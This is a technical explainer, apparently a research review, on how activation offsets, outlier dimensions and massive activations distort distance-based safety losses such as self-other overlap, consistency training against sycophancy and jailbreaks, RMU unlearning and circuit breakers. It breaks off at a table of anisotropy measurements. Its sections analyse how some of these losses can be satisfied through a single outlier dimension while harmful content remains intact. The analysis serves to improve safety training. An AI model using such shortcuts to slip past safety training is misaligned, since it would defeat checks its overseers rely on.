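# How anisotropy and outlier dimensions distort safety objectives based on activation distances

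## Activation distances and the safety methods that use them

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text, and it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, to do so. Most methods for making these models safer act on the output. Developers collect examples of good and bad answers and train the model toward the good ones. A smaller family of methods acts on the activations. Researchers measure the distance between the activations for two different texts, or for one text before and after training, and train the model to reduce or increase that distance. The aims range from reducing deception to removing knowledge about pathogens. However, a few activations can be so large, or vary so much, that the usual distance measures mostly reflect those few.

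### Activations, the residual stream and normalisation

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of several thousand numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Each position in the stored vector is a dimension. A direction is any vector of length one in the same space, and it usually combines many dimensions.

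Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers work on a running sum. Each token starts out as a vector $x$ from a lookup table; the first layer adds something to it, the second adds something to the result, and so on to the end. This running vector is the residual stream. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, write out what one layer does, which comes to two additions:

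$$x' = x + \mathrm{ATTN}(\mathrm{norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(x'))$$

ATTN is attention, which brings in information from other tokens. MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. The remaining piece, norm, is a normalisation step, and it comes in two common versions. LayerNorm takes one activation, subtracts the average of its $d$ numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each dimension by a learned gain $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, the proposal of *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), drops the subtraction and the bias:

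$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

RMSNorm is based on the hypothesis that LayerNorm works because of its rescaling, so a network can do without subtracting the mean. The Llama, Mistral and Gemma models in most of the experiments below all use RMSNorm.

Both versions fix the overall size of the output. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the outputs always lie on an ellipsoid, which for RMSNorm is centred at the origin and has a shape that depends only on the gains. Doubling the activation leaves $\mathrm{norm}(x)$ unchanged. But the running sum passes from layer to layer without being normalised, so it can grow freely, and safety methods that measure distances in the residual stream usually measure them on this raw sum. A dimension with an enormous raw value and a tiny gain at the next normalisation step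 can therefore contribute a lot to the distance but very little to what the next layer computes.

LayerNorm subtracts the average of the numbers within each activation. This is easy to confuse with the average activation over many tokens, a vector that LayerNorm does not remove and that matters much more here.

### Squared distance, mean squared error and cosine

For two activations $h$ and $h'$ with $d$ dimensions, the squared Euclidean distance is

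$$\|h-h'\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (h_i-h'_i)^2$$

Mean squared error is the same sum divided by $d$. Euclidean distance proper is the square root of the sum. Some of the objectives below use the root and some the square. The difference shows in training: the gradient of the root has the same size however far apart the activations are, while the gradient of the square grows with the gap. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, as seen from the origin:

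$$\cos(h,h') = \frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

Adding the same vector to both activations doesn't change the squared distance between them, but rescaling them does. A difference of 1 counts the same in a dimension whose values range over hundreds as in one whose values range over hundredths. The cosine between two activations doesn't depend on their lengths, but adding the same vector to both can change it completely. Rotating the whole space changes neither measure. Neither measure accounts for how a difference between activations affects the rest of the model.

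A made-up example shows how differently cosine similarity and squared distance can measure the same pair of activations. Two activations have 100 dimensions each. The first dimension is 100 in both, and the other 99 are +1 or −1, with opposite signs in the two activations. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so they look nearly identical even though they differ in 99 of 100 dimensions. Their squared distance is 396, none of it from the first dimension. If the first dimension of one activation drops from 100 to 90, the cosine similarity barely changes, but the squared distance rises to 496, and the first dimension accounts for a fifth of it.

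### Offsets, outlier dimensions, massive activations and dominant components

The mean activation of many ordinary tokens at one layer, called the mean offset $\mu$, is typically well away from zero. Since every activation contains roughly the same $\mu$, the activations all point in roughly the same direction from the origin and together look like a narrow cone. Anisotropy means any uneven spread of activations over directions, and researchers often measure it as the average cosine between the activations of unrelated tokens. But a large offset produces a high average cosine even when the activations scatter perfectly evenly around $\mu$, so a high average does not by itself show that the spread around $\mu$ is uneven.

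An outlier dimension, also called a rogue dimension, is a single coordinate whose mean or variance is far larger than that of the others. Such coordinates are slightly odd because, in principle, rotating the residual stream and the weights together leaves the model's function unchanged, so no coordinate should be special. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* cites recent work showing that some coordinates are special in practice. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each dimension, and it rules out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes.

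A massive activation is an extremely large value in a fixed dimension at only a few tokens, typically the first token of the text or a delimiter such as a full stop. At other tokens, that dimension may have ordinary values. Whether massive activations affect a distance therefore depends on which tokens are averaged, and safety papers differ on this.

Dominant components are a matter of variance. Subtract the mean from a set of activations, and principal component analysis finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The first few are the dominant components and the rest are the minor ones. A dominant component usually mixes many coordinates, though if one coordinate varies enormously the top component will more or less line up with it. The opposite case is possible as well. A coordinate that sits at 100 for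 every token is an outlier dimension and may supply most of the mean offset, yet it has no variance and so plays no part in any dominant component. (If an analyst skips the subtraction, the first "component" will mostly be the mean offset under another name.)

Each of these has standard corrections. Centring subtracts $\mu$ from every activation. This doesn't change the Euclidean distance between two activations, because $\mu$ cancels in the difference, but it can change their cosine a great deal. Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, which reduces the influence of outlier dimensions but leaves correlations between dimensions in place. Whitening applies a linear map that gives the activations equal variance in every direction and removes correlations. Euclidean distance after whitening is called Mahalanobis distance, and its square is $(h-h')^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-h')$,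 where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix.

### Losses that pull activations together

In the formulas below, $h(x)$ is the activation that the model being trained computes for a text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ is the activation that a frozen copy of the original model computes at the same layer and token.

Self-other overlap is an attempt to make models less deceptive. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from research on empathy, where some studies associate altruism with similar brain responses to one's own and other people's distress. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in who the text is about. In one, the model itself plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself; in its twin, a burglar called Bob has the plan and the model suggests a room to Bob. The loss is the mean squared error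 between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SOO}} = \tfrac{1}{d}\,\| a(x_{\mathrm{self}}) - a(x_{\mathrm{other}}) \|^2$$

Here $a$ is the output of the attention step at one chosen layer, layer 19 in Mistral-7B for example, before the model adds it to the residual stream. That detail matters for everything that follows, because findings about the offset and outliers of the residual stream need not carry over to the output of a single attention step. Both activations also come from the model in training. In the language-model experiments no other term in the loss holds either of them in place, so the loss falls if the two outputs converge, and it falls too if both simply shrink. (A smaller experiment by the same team, with game-playing agents, did add a term that keeps the agent's behaviour near its starting point.)

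Activation consistency training deals with prompts that lead a model astray. A user may state a wrong opinion and the model agrees with it, which is sycophancy, or may wrap a forbidden request in role-play and get an answer, which is a jailbreak. In both cases there is a clean prompt, without the distracting text, that the model handles well. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train the model to have the same residual stream on the wrapped prompt as the original model has on the clean one:

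$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\, \big\| h_{t,l}(x_{\mathrm{wrapped}}) - h_{0,t,l}(x_{\mathrm{clean}}) \big\|^2$$

The average runs over all layers $l$ and the tokens $t$ in the longest suffix the two prompts share. Irpan and colleagues first tried all token positions, but training became unstable. The clean target stays fixed, so the two activations cannot shift together as they can in self-other overlap. Because the average weights all layers equally, a layer whose activations are twice as long contributes about four times as much to the loss for the same relative error. The loss has a weight of only 0.0001 in training because even small gradients of this kind can change a model's behaviour a lot.

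### Losses that push activations away

Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. The forget set is the data whose influence should go; the retain set is data on which the model should behave as before. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security, together with a method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), for getting rid of the biological and computing parts. As late as November 2026, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counted RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

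$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathrm{forget}} \| h(x) - c\,u \|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathrm{retain}} \| h(x) - h_0(x) \|^2$$

The first term pulls every forget-set activation at one layer toward the same point, a random unit vector $u$ times a constant $c$. The second term keeps retain-set activations close to their original values.

The random vector's direction is only partly random. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), its entries are drawn from the range between 0 and 1, so none is negative. With thousands of dimensions, such a vector has a cosine of about 0.87 with the vector whose entries are all equal, and two independent draws have a cosine of about 0.75 with each other. LayerNorm would subtract the component along the equal-entry vector at the next step, but RMSNorm does not.

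It also matters that $c\,u$ is a fixed place in activation space, so that the distance to it includes the whole mean offset. This was not so in the first version of the method in *The WMDP Benchmark*. That version set the target at $h_0(x) + c\,v$, where $v$ was the activation for a prompt calling the model a novice in some topic minus the activation for a prompt calling it an expert. A target of this kind moves with the activation, and the offset cancels. Later variants go both ways:

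- *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* includes one that returns to a relative target, with random noise in the place of $v$.
- Dang and colleagues keep the fixed direction but let $c$ grow with the length of the original activation, because they found that the forget loss fails to converge where activations are longer than $c$.
- *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) replaces $u$ with a pattern of +1 and −1 and weights each dimension by its importance for the forget set, which makes the stored coordinates part of the method.

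Circuit breakers have a related purpose: to make a model fall apart, so to speak, whenever it begins to produce harmful text, whatever trick brought it there. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried random targets as well and settled on a cosine:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CB}} = c_s\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big( \cos( h(x_{\mathrm{harm}}), h_0(x_{\mathrm{harm}}) ) \big) + c_r\, \| h(x_{\mathrm{benign}}) - h_0(x_{\mathrm{benign}}) \|$$

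ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the push stops once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. During training, the weight $c_s$ falls by half while $c_r$ rises from zero to the same value. The two terms of the loss use different measures, which are insensitive to different changes. The cosine term does not limit the length of a harmful activation, while the Euclidean term does limit the length of a benign one.

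*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) restates the circuit-breaker loss with a square on the benign term, which Zou and colleagues' algorithm does not have. The discrepancy is small, but the square gives more weight to tokens with very large deviations, which are likely to include tokens with massive activations.

Representation bending, the method of Yousefpour and colleagues, uses Euclidean distance for the push as well:

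$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RB}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\| h(x_{\mathrm{safe}}) - h_0(x_{\mathrm{safe}}) \| - \alpha \| h(x_{\mathrm{unsafe}}) - h_0(x_{\mathrm{unsafe}}) \| - \beta\, C + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}$$

The safe texts include refusals of harmful requests. $C$ is the average cosine similarity between the model's activations on different harmful requests, and rewarding it makes the model respond to all of them in the same way. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model's predictions on safe text have moved from the original model's. The second term has a minus sign and no lower bound, so the loss can decrease indefinitely. Simko and colleagues point out that training therefore needs careful stopping rules.

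Yousefpour and colleagues describe their method as bending activations away from unsafe states and toward safe ones. The formula is more modest. Each distance in it compares the new model with the old one on the same text, and no term compares a safe activation with an unsafe one. The same goes for circuit breakers. Simko and colleagues noticed the gap and filled it with a triplet loss, a tool from face recognition that asks for an item to lie closer to a "positive" example than to a "negative" one by some margin $m$. They use two of them:

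$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harm}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big( d(h_{\mathrm{harm}}, \bar h_{\mathrm{harm}}) - d(h_{\mathrm{harm}}, h_{0,\mathrm{harm}}) + m_1 \big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{benign}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big( d(h_{\mathrm{benign}}, h_{0,\mathrm{benign}}) - d(h_{\mathrm{benign}}, \bar h_{\mathrm{harm}}) + m_2 \big)$$

where $\bar h_{\mathrm{harm}}$ is the mean of the new harmful activations in the current batch. Harmful activations should gather around their own mean and leave their old positions; benign ones should stay where they were and keep clear of the harmful mean. The full loss adds a KL term for benign text. Each $d$ is whatever distance the user picks, and the four need not be the same, so the choice between Euclidean and cosine becomes a setting to tune.

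### Bounds and additions

Latent adversarial training uses a distance as a fence. A model should behave well even on inputs that nobody thought to test, and Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, stand in for such inputs with disturbances of the activations. An inner search looks for the disturbance $\delta$ that harms the output most, and the outer training loop teaches the model to cope with it:

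$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big( g_\theta(h(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i \big)$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the part of the model after the disturbed layer, $y_i$ is the correct output, and $\epsilon$ is the largest disturbance allowed. With $p=2$, the norm is Euclidean length, so the limit is the same in every direction. A disturbance of size $\epsilon$ may be huge for a dimension that hardly varies and trivial for an outlier dimension. Casper and colleagues note that neurons, unlike pixels in an image, need not have comparable ranges, so they also tried a normalised distance. They clip the disturbed activations to the smallest and largest values that occur across all neurons in the batch. Taken literally, this means the whole layer shares one pair of limits, which a single outlier dimension could set, leaving the clipping with almost no effect on the other dimensions.

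Additive steering needs no training. While the model runs, an operator adds a vector to the residual stream at some layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \mathbb{E}[h(x_{+})] - \mathbb{E}[h(x_{-})]$$

The vector $v$ is usually a difference in means, which is the mean activation on prompts that show some behaviour minus the mean on prompts that show the opposite. Any offset common to the two sets cancels in $v$ but remains in $h$. The next normalisation step divides by the length of $h + \alpha v$, so the same $\alpha v$ has less effect on a long activation than on a short one.

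### The question in measurable form

Whether the lopsided geometry distorts these objectives comes down to two things that researchers can test. Take a difference $\delta = h - h'$ from any of the squared distances above, and a small set $S$ of dimensions. The share of the distance that comes from $S$ is

$$s_S = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \delta_i^2}{\|\delta\|^2}$$

For a direction $w$ instead of a set of dimensions, the share is $(\delta \cdot w)^2 / \|\delta\|^2$. For cosine similarity, dimension $i$ contributes $h_i h'_i / (\|h\|\,\|h'\|)$, which can be large even when $\delta_i$ is zero. Computing these numbers requires access to the model's activations but no training. If five dimensions out of 4,096 make up most of $s$, the loss mostly measures differences in those five.

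That alone would not show a problem, since the five dimensions might carry exactly the information the method is meant to capture. The second test is to change their share of the distance by removing them, rescaling them or whitening the activations inside the loss, then train or steer again and see whether the model behaves differently.

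## What the algebra predicts

The formulas for squared distance and cosine similarity determine how much a constant offset or a high-variance dimension can add to each loss, and how large a gradient each loss applies to it. How a trained model responds to those gradients has to be measured.

### One term per dimension

Draw two activations at random from unrelated texts. If dimension $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the expected squared difference there is

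$$\mathbb{E}\,(h_i-h'_i)^2 = 2\sigma_i^2$$

The mean has dropped out, so a constant offset adds nothing to the Euclidean distance, however large it is. Cosine similarity also splits into one term per dimension, $h_i h'_i / (\|h\|\,\|h'\|)$. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged these terms over random pairs of tokens to find out which dimensions make activations look alike. The numerator averages $\mu_i^2$, and adding up the dimensions gives approximately

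$$\mathbb{E}\cos(h,h') \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) derives an expression of this kind by treating each activation as a shared mean plus random noise. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) notes that when the mean is zero, the average cosine is also zero, whatever the shape of the distribution.

In an invented example, activations have 1,000 dimensions. In 999 of them, the values have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so together those dimensions add about 250 to an activation's squared length. The last dimension is 30 for every token, which adds 900. Two unrelated activations therefore have a cosine of about 900/1,150, or 0.78, when it would be about 0 without the last dimension. The squared distance between them is about 500 with or without the last dimension.

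If the odd dimension instead has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20, the average cosine falls to 0, and the usual test shows no anisotropy. But the odd dimension contributes 800 of the expected squared distance of 1,300, about 62%. It also strongly affects the cosine of individual pairs, which is about 0.62 if both activations have a value of 20 in that dimension and about −0.62 if one has 20 and the other −20. Timkey and van Schijndel likewise observe that a large constant dimension raises the average cosine but has little effect on which pairs are more similar, while a dimension with mean zero and high variance does the reverse.

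The odd dimension affects comparisons between pairs even more than the 62% figure suggests. Each dimension contributes to the variance of squared distance across pairs in proportion to the fourth power of its standard deviation. If the values follow a bell curve, the odd dimension accounts for 99.96% of that variance, so ranking pairs of texts by this distance would in effect rank them by their difference in that one dimension.

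Averaging over tokens also changes cosine similarity. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* shows that averaging shrinks the noise but leaves the shared mean unchanged. In the example with the constant 30, averaging ten independent tokens on each side raises the cosine from 0.78 to 0.97 and reduces the squared distance from 500 to 50, though the texts are no more alike than before.

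### Principal components and rotation

Switching from stored dimensions to principal components amounts to rotating the axes, as Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, explains, and a rotation changes neither lengths nor angles. The squared distance therefore splits just as neatly along the components $v_k$:

$$\|h-h'\|^2 = \sum_k \big((h-h')\cdot v_k\big)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big((h-h')\cdot v_k\big)^2 = 2\lambda_k$$

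Here $\lambda_k$ is the variance along component $k$. For unrelated activations, a component's share of the expected squared distance equals its share of the total variance, which most software for principal component analysis reports.

Euclidean distance is therefore the same whether a high-variance direction lies along a single coordinate, as an outlier dimension does, or is spread across many. In the version of the example with a standard deviation of 20, the activations could be rotated so that the high-variance direction becomes an equal mix of all 1,000 coordinates. Every coordinate would then have a standard deviation of about 0.81 and supply 0.1% of the expected distance. A researcher looking for outlier dimensions would find none, but one direction would still supply 62%. Standardising would divide every coordinate by the same 0.81, so it would not change that share. Whitening would,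 because it equalises the variance across directions.

### Related pairs and weak signals

Those shares hold for unrelated activations, but safety losses usually compare related ones. Self-other overlap compares two prompts that differ in who the text is about, and consistency training compares a prompt with and without a distracting wrapper. If the two activations have the same mean and variance in dimension $i$, with correlation $\rho_i$, their expected squared difference in that dimension shrinks to $2\sigma_i^2(1-\rho_i)$.

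That can change the share a lot. Suppose the odd dimension, with its standard deviation of 20, mostly tracks a token's position in the text, so its values nearly agree across the two prompts, with a correlation of 0.99. The ordinary dimensions have a correlation of 0.9. The odd dimension then adds 8 and the others together add 50, so its share is 14%. If the two correlations are swapped, its share becomes 94%, even though the variances are the same. A share measured on random tokens therefore predicts little about a loss on matched prompts, so the share has to be computed on the pairs that the loss uses.

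A weak signal on one ordinary dimension makes up little of the squared distance, with or without the outlier, because nearly 1,000 other dimensions add noise. Suppose the property a safety method targets appears as a gap of 1, or two standard deviations, on one such dimension. That gap adds 1 to a squared distance of roughly 1,300, less than 0.1%. Standardising turns the gap into 2 and its square into 4, but every dimension now contributes 2 on average, for a total of 2,000, so the signal's share rises only to about 0.2%. Deleting the outlier dimension instead gives the same share.

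Combining many pairs can make a weak signal detectable, because the gap points in the same direction in every pair while the noise varies. When 1,000 unrelated activations are averaged on each side, as for a difference-in-means vector, noise contributes about 1.3 to the squared distance between the two means and the signal contributes 1, so the signal is over 40% of the total. Removing the outlier dimension does help noticeably here, reducing the noise to 0.5 and raising the signal's share to two thirds. Training can benefit in a similar way because it sums gradients over many pairs, though the reported loss will still look like noise.

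### A shortcut to a right angle

The circuit-breaker loss of Zou and colleagues is satisfied once the new activation for a harmful text is perpendicular to the old one. Return to the constant odd dimension. The original activation is 30 there and some vector $z$ elsewhere, with $\|z\|^2 \approx 250$. Leave $z$ exactly as it is and change the 30 to $x$. The dot product with the original is

$$30x + 250$$

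and it reaches zero at $x \approx -8.3$. The loss is then at its minimum, with 999 of 1,000 dimensions untouched. If the harmful content was in those 999, all of it is still there.

The shortcut also requires a relatively small move. It shifts the activation by 38.3, not much more than the 33.9 needed to shrink the activation to zero. Getting the same result while holding the outlier dimension at 30 requires a move of about 73, because the vector formed by the other 999 dimensions has to reverse direction and grow to 3.6 times its original length.

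*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) identifies a related shortcut. Cosine can fall either because the original activation has been removed or because a large random vector has been added to it. In the example, adding a perpendicular vector lowers the cosine to 0.1 once the activation is about ten times its original length, even though the original is still fully present. Sondej and Yang observed that activations do tend to grow under cosine losses, and they replaced the cosine with a dot product, which adding a perpendicular vector cannot lower. However, the dot product doesn't fix the problem with the constant dimension, because $30x+250$ is zero at the same $x$ as the cosine. Subtracting the mean first would fix it, because the original would then have a 0 in that dimension and no value of $x$ could change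 the dot product.

### A single enormous token

Losses also sum over tokens, so a massive activation in one token can dominate the total, just as an outlier dimension can dominate the distance for one activation. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual criterion of a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Suppose a text has 512 tokens of the constant-30 kind, each with a squared length of 1,150, and one of them also has a value of 1,000 in some dimension. The squared distances from the 512 tokens to a fixed target near the origin add up to about 1.59 million, and the single value of 1,000 contributes 1 million of that, or 63%. The unlearning method RMU also measures distance to a fixed target, but its target vector is long, which increases every token's distance and so reduces the single value's share.

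However, a value of 1,000 is fairly mild. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the affected token reaches levels hundreds or thousands of times those of other tokens. If one of 512 tokens has an activation vector only 100 times as long as the others, it supplies 95% of the squared loss. Most of this effect comes from squaring the distances. If the loss sums unsquared distances instead, the value of 1,000 contributes around 5%.

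Whether any of this matters depends on which activations the loss compares. In a causal model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself, as the attention mask in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows. If two prompts begin with the same token, and most models insert a fixed one at the start, its activation is identical in both, and the largest number in the layer cancels to exactly zero. Self-other overlap would benefit from this even if it used the residual stream. The loss of Irpan and colleagues leaves out the first token altogether, because the suffix that two different prompts share cannot include it. A massive activation on a full stop in the middle of a text is not guaranteed to cancel.

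Retain losses are an intermediate case. They compare the model being trained with its frozen original on the same text, so the first token's activations cancel at first but stop cancelling as soon as the weights change. If every activation drifts by 1%, the massive value moves by 10 and again accounts for 63% of the squared penalty.

### The pull on each dimension

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the opposite way. With respect to the activation $h$, and with $t$ as the other activation or the target, the gradients are

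$$\nabla_h\|h-t\|^2 = 2(h-t), \qquad \nabla_h\|h-t\| = \frac{h-t}{\|h-t\|}$$

$$\nabla_h \cos(h,t) = \frac{1}{\|h\|}\left(\frac{t}{\|t\|}-\cos(h,t)\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}\right)$$

With squared distance, the gradient in each dimension is proportional to the gap between the two activations in that dimension. If the outlier dimension has a standard deviation of 20, the typical gap between unrelated activations is about 28 there and 0.7 in an ordinary dimension, so the gradient is 40 times as large. If activations could move freely, each gradient step would still close the same fraction of every gap, and the other 999 dimensions would converge as fast as the outlier. Training neglects them only if it is constrained by a limited number of steps, by weights that cannot satisfy every dimension at once, or by a second loss term that opposes the first.

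The gradient of the plain distance always has length 1, so a larger component in the outlier dimension leaves less for the others. In the example, the gradient in the other dimensions is 38% smaller than it would be without the outlier dimension.

The offset reappears when the target is fixed. If the target is near the origin and the outlier dimension is constant at 30, 78% of the squared gradient lies on that dimension, and the gradient component there is the same for every token. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, make the related point that RMU's gradient has large components along the principal directions of the activations.

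The constant odd dimension produces practically all of the 0.78 cosine similarity between unrelated activations, but it carries only about 10% of the squared gradient. Its larger effect is to weaken the whole gradient, which is 3.4 times smaller than it would be with no offset. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025), which studies image models trained on cosine similarity, gives the gradient's size as $\sin\varphi/\|h\|$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two vectors. Long activations and small angles therefore both slow training. The gradient is also perpendicular to $h$, so a step along it can lengthen the activation but never shorten it. This would account for the growth that Sondej and Yang saw.

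The same formula implies that the circuit-breaker loss has zero gradient at the start of training, when the new and old activations coincide and the angle between them is zero. A small disturbance, such as rounding error, has to move the activation first, and the loss then pushes it further in whatever perpendicular direction the disturbance took. So the gradient does not itself single out the shortcut through the outlier dimension. Lowering that dimension's value of 30 is a rather inefficient first move, because only 47% of the change turns the activation and the rest shortens it. The shortcut exists, but the algebra gives no reason to think that training must find it.

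### Weights and optimisers

No training run moves activations freely. It changes weights, which all texts share. To first order, a step of size $\eta$ on text $x$ changes the activation for another text $x'$ by

$$\Delta h(x') = -\eta\, J(x')\,J(x)^\top g(x)$$

where $g$ is the gradient from above and the matrix $J$ records how the activation responds to each weight. Xiao and colleagues replace the product of the two $J$ matrices with a multiple of the identity, as if every direction were equally easy to move, and use this to prove theorems about unlearning along dominant components. They acknowledge that the approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and their proof assumes plain stochastic gradient descent.

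A single linear layer shows what the weights can add. The update to its weight matrix is the gradient at its output times the activation $a$ at its input, so its effect on another text with input $a'$ is proportional to $a \cdot a'$. If the inputs share the constant 30, that product is 78% as large for an unrelated text as for the text in training. An update meant for a recipe for nerve gas then also shifts the activations for a recipe for soup, at nearly four fifths of the strength. This happens even where the offset has cancelled out of the loss, and normalising the inputs does not prevent it, since dividing an activation by its length leaves its angle to others alone. (The learned gains can change the angle, in either direction.)

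The Adam optimiser divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. In a matrix that writes to the residual stream, each row of weights feeds one dimension. The outlier dimension's row may have gradients 40 times larger than the rest, but Adam largely removes this difference, so all dimensions move at roughly the same speed. The ordinary dimensions, with gaps of 0.7 to close instead of 28, then finish long before the outlier, which reverses the prediction from the raw gradient.

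Adam can make this correction only if the high variance lies in a stored coordinate. If the same variance lies along a mixture of all coordinates, no row stands out for Adam to correct. Euclidean distance is the same in both cases, but training with Adam is not. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that when the parameters are rotated, the path of stochastic gradient descent rotates with them, and shows that Adam's does not. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the difference to Adam's squaring of individual gradient entries, which does not commute with a general rotation. Adam's path does transform with the parameters when coordinates only change order or sign, because squaring commutes with reordering and removes the signs. In one of Singh's experiments, copies of a transformer differed only by a rotation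 inside each attention head that left their outputs identical. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine attention were 56% apart. Under gradient descent, they stayed together up to rounding noise. Singh's rotations act inside the attention heads and not on the residual stream, so the experiment supports the principle but does not measure how large the effect is for any safety loss.

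### What later layers do with a difference

Every later layer reads the activation after normalisation, which can nearly remove a large distance. Lowering the token's massive value from 1,000 to 900 produces a squared distance of 10,000, twenty times the figure for two unrelated ordinary tokens. But the massive value makes up nearly the whole length of the activation, so after RMSNorm it is 31.6 in both cases, and the other dimensions stay close to zero. The next layer therefore receives almost the same input. The difference remains in the unnormalised activation, however, and can matter later. Sun and colleagues found that a few late layers remove massive activations by adding a value of the opposite sign. If those layers still subtract 1,000, they leave −100 behind.

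The shortcut to a right angle has the opposite effect. Changing the constant from 30 to −8.3 leaves the other 999 dimensions unchanged in the residual stream, but it shortens the activation from 33.9 to 17.9. After normalisation, those 999 values are therefore 1.9 times as large as they would otherwise be. This might well change the model's behaviour, but if anything it would make the harmful content stronger.

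Finally, a feature's share of the distance can differ greatly from its importance to the computation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one simple and one highly nonlinear, and got both right on new data. In its last hidden layer, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one around 5%, although the output used them in the same way. A squared distance on that layer would mostly compare the simple feature. A loss that concentrates on dominant components may therefore measure a real feature, but the wrong one for its purpose. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) raises the same concern about autoencoders, which are trained to compress activations and reconstruct them under a squared error. They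 favour high-variance features and may neglect others that play an important part in what the model computes.

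## Measurements of the cone and of outlier dimensions

The examples above used invented numbers. Since 2019, researchers have measured how large the offset and the outliers are in real models on ordinary text. They first did so to learn what similarity scores reveal about word meaning, and later to run models in low-precision arithmetic, where one very large value can make the rounding of all the others less accurate. These results cannot establish whether the offset and the outliers distort a safety loss, because most of the studies describe random tokens, whereas safety losses usually compare matched ones, and none involved training a model to change an activation distance.

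### Average cosine between unrelated tokens

Kawin Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) introduced the usual measure of anisotropy, the expected cosine similarity between the representations of two randomly chosen tokens. According to Timkey and van Schijndel, Ethayarajh found that random words had highly similar representations, and that the similarity was almost perfect in GPT-2's final layer. In later layers, two random words were nearly as similar as two uses of the same word. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 loses most of its distinctions between words just before predicting one.

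An average over pairs can't settle the matter, because it hides how much each dimension contributes.

### A few dimensions out of 768

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each dimension contributes to cosine similarity in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four models from 2018 and 2019 with 12 layers and 768 dimensions each. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia through the models in 128-token passages, drew 500,000 random pairs of token vectors and split each pair's cosine into one term per dimension. For comparison, they did the same with Word2Vec and GloVe, older systems that give each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers.

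They also removed the dimensions with the largest contributions and recomputed the cosine of every pair. The squared correlation between the old and new cosines, $r^2$, measures how much of the variation across pairs the remaining dimensions explain.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top dimension | Share from top three | $r^2$ without top dimension | $r^2$ without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
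| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 28% | 81% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
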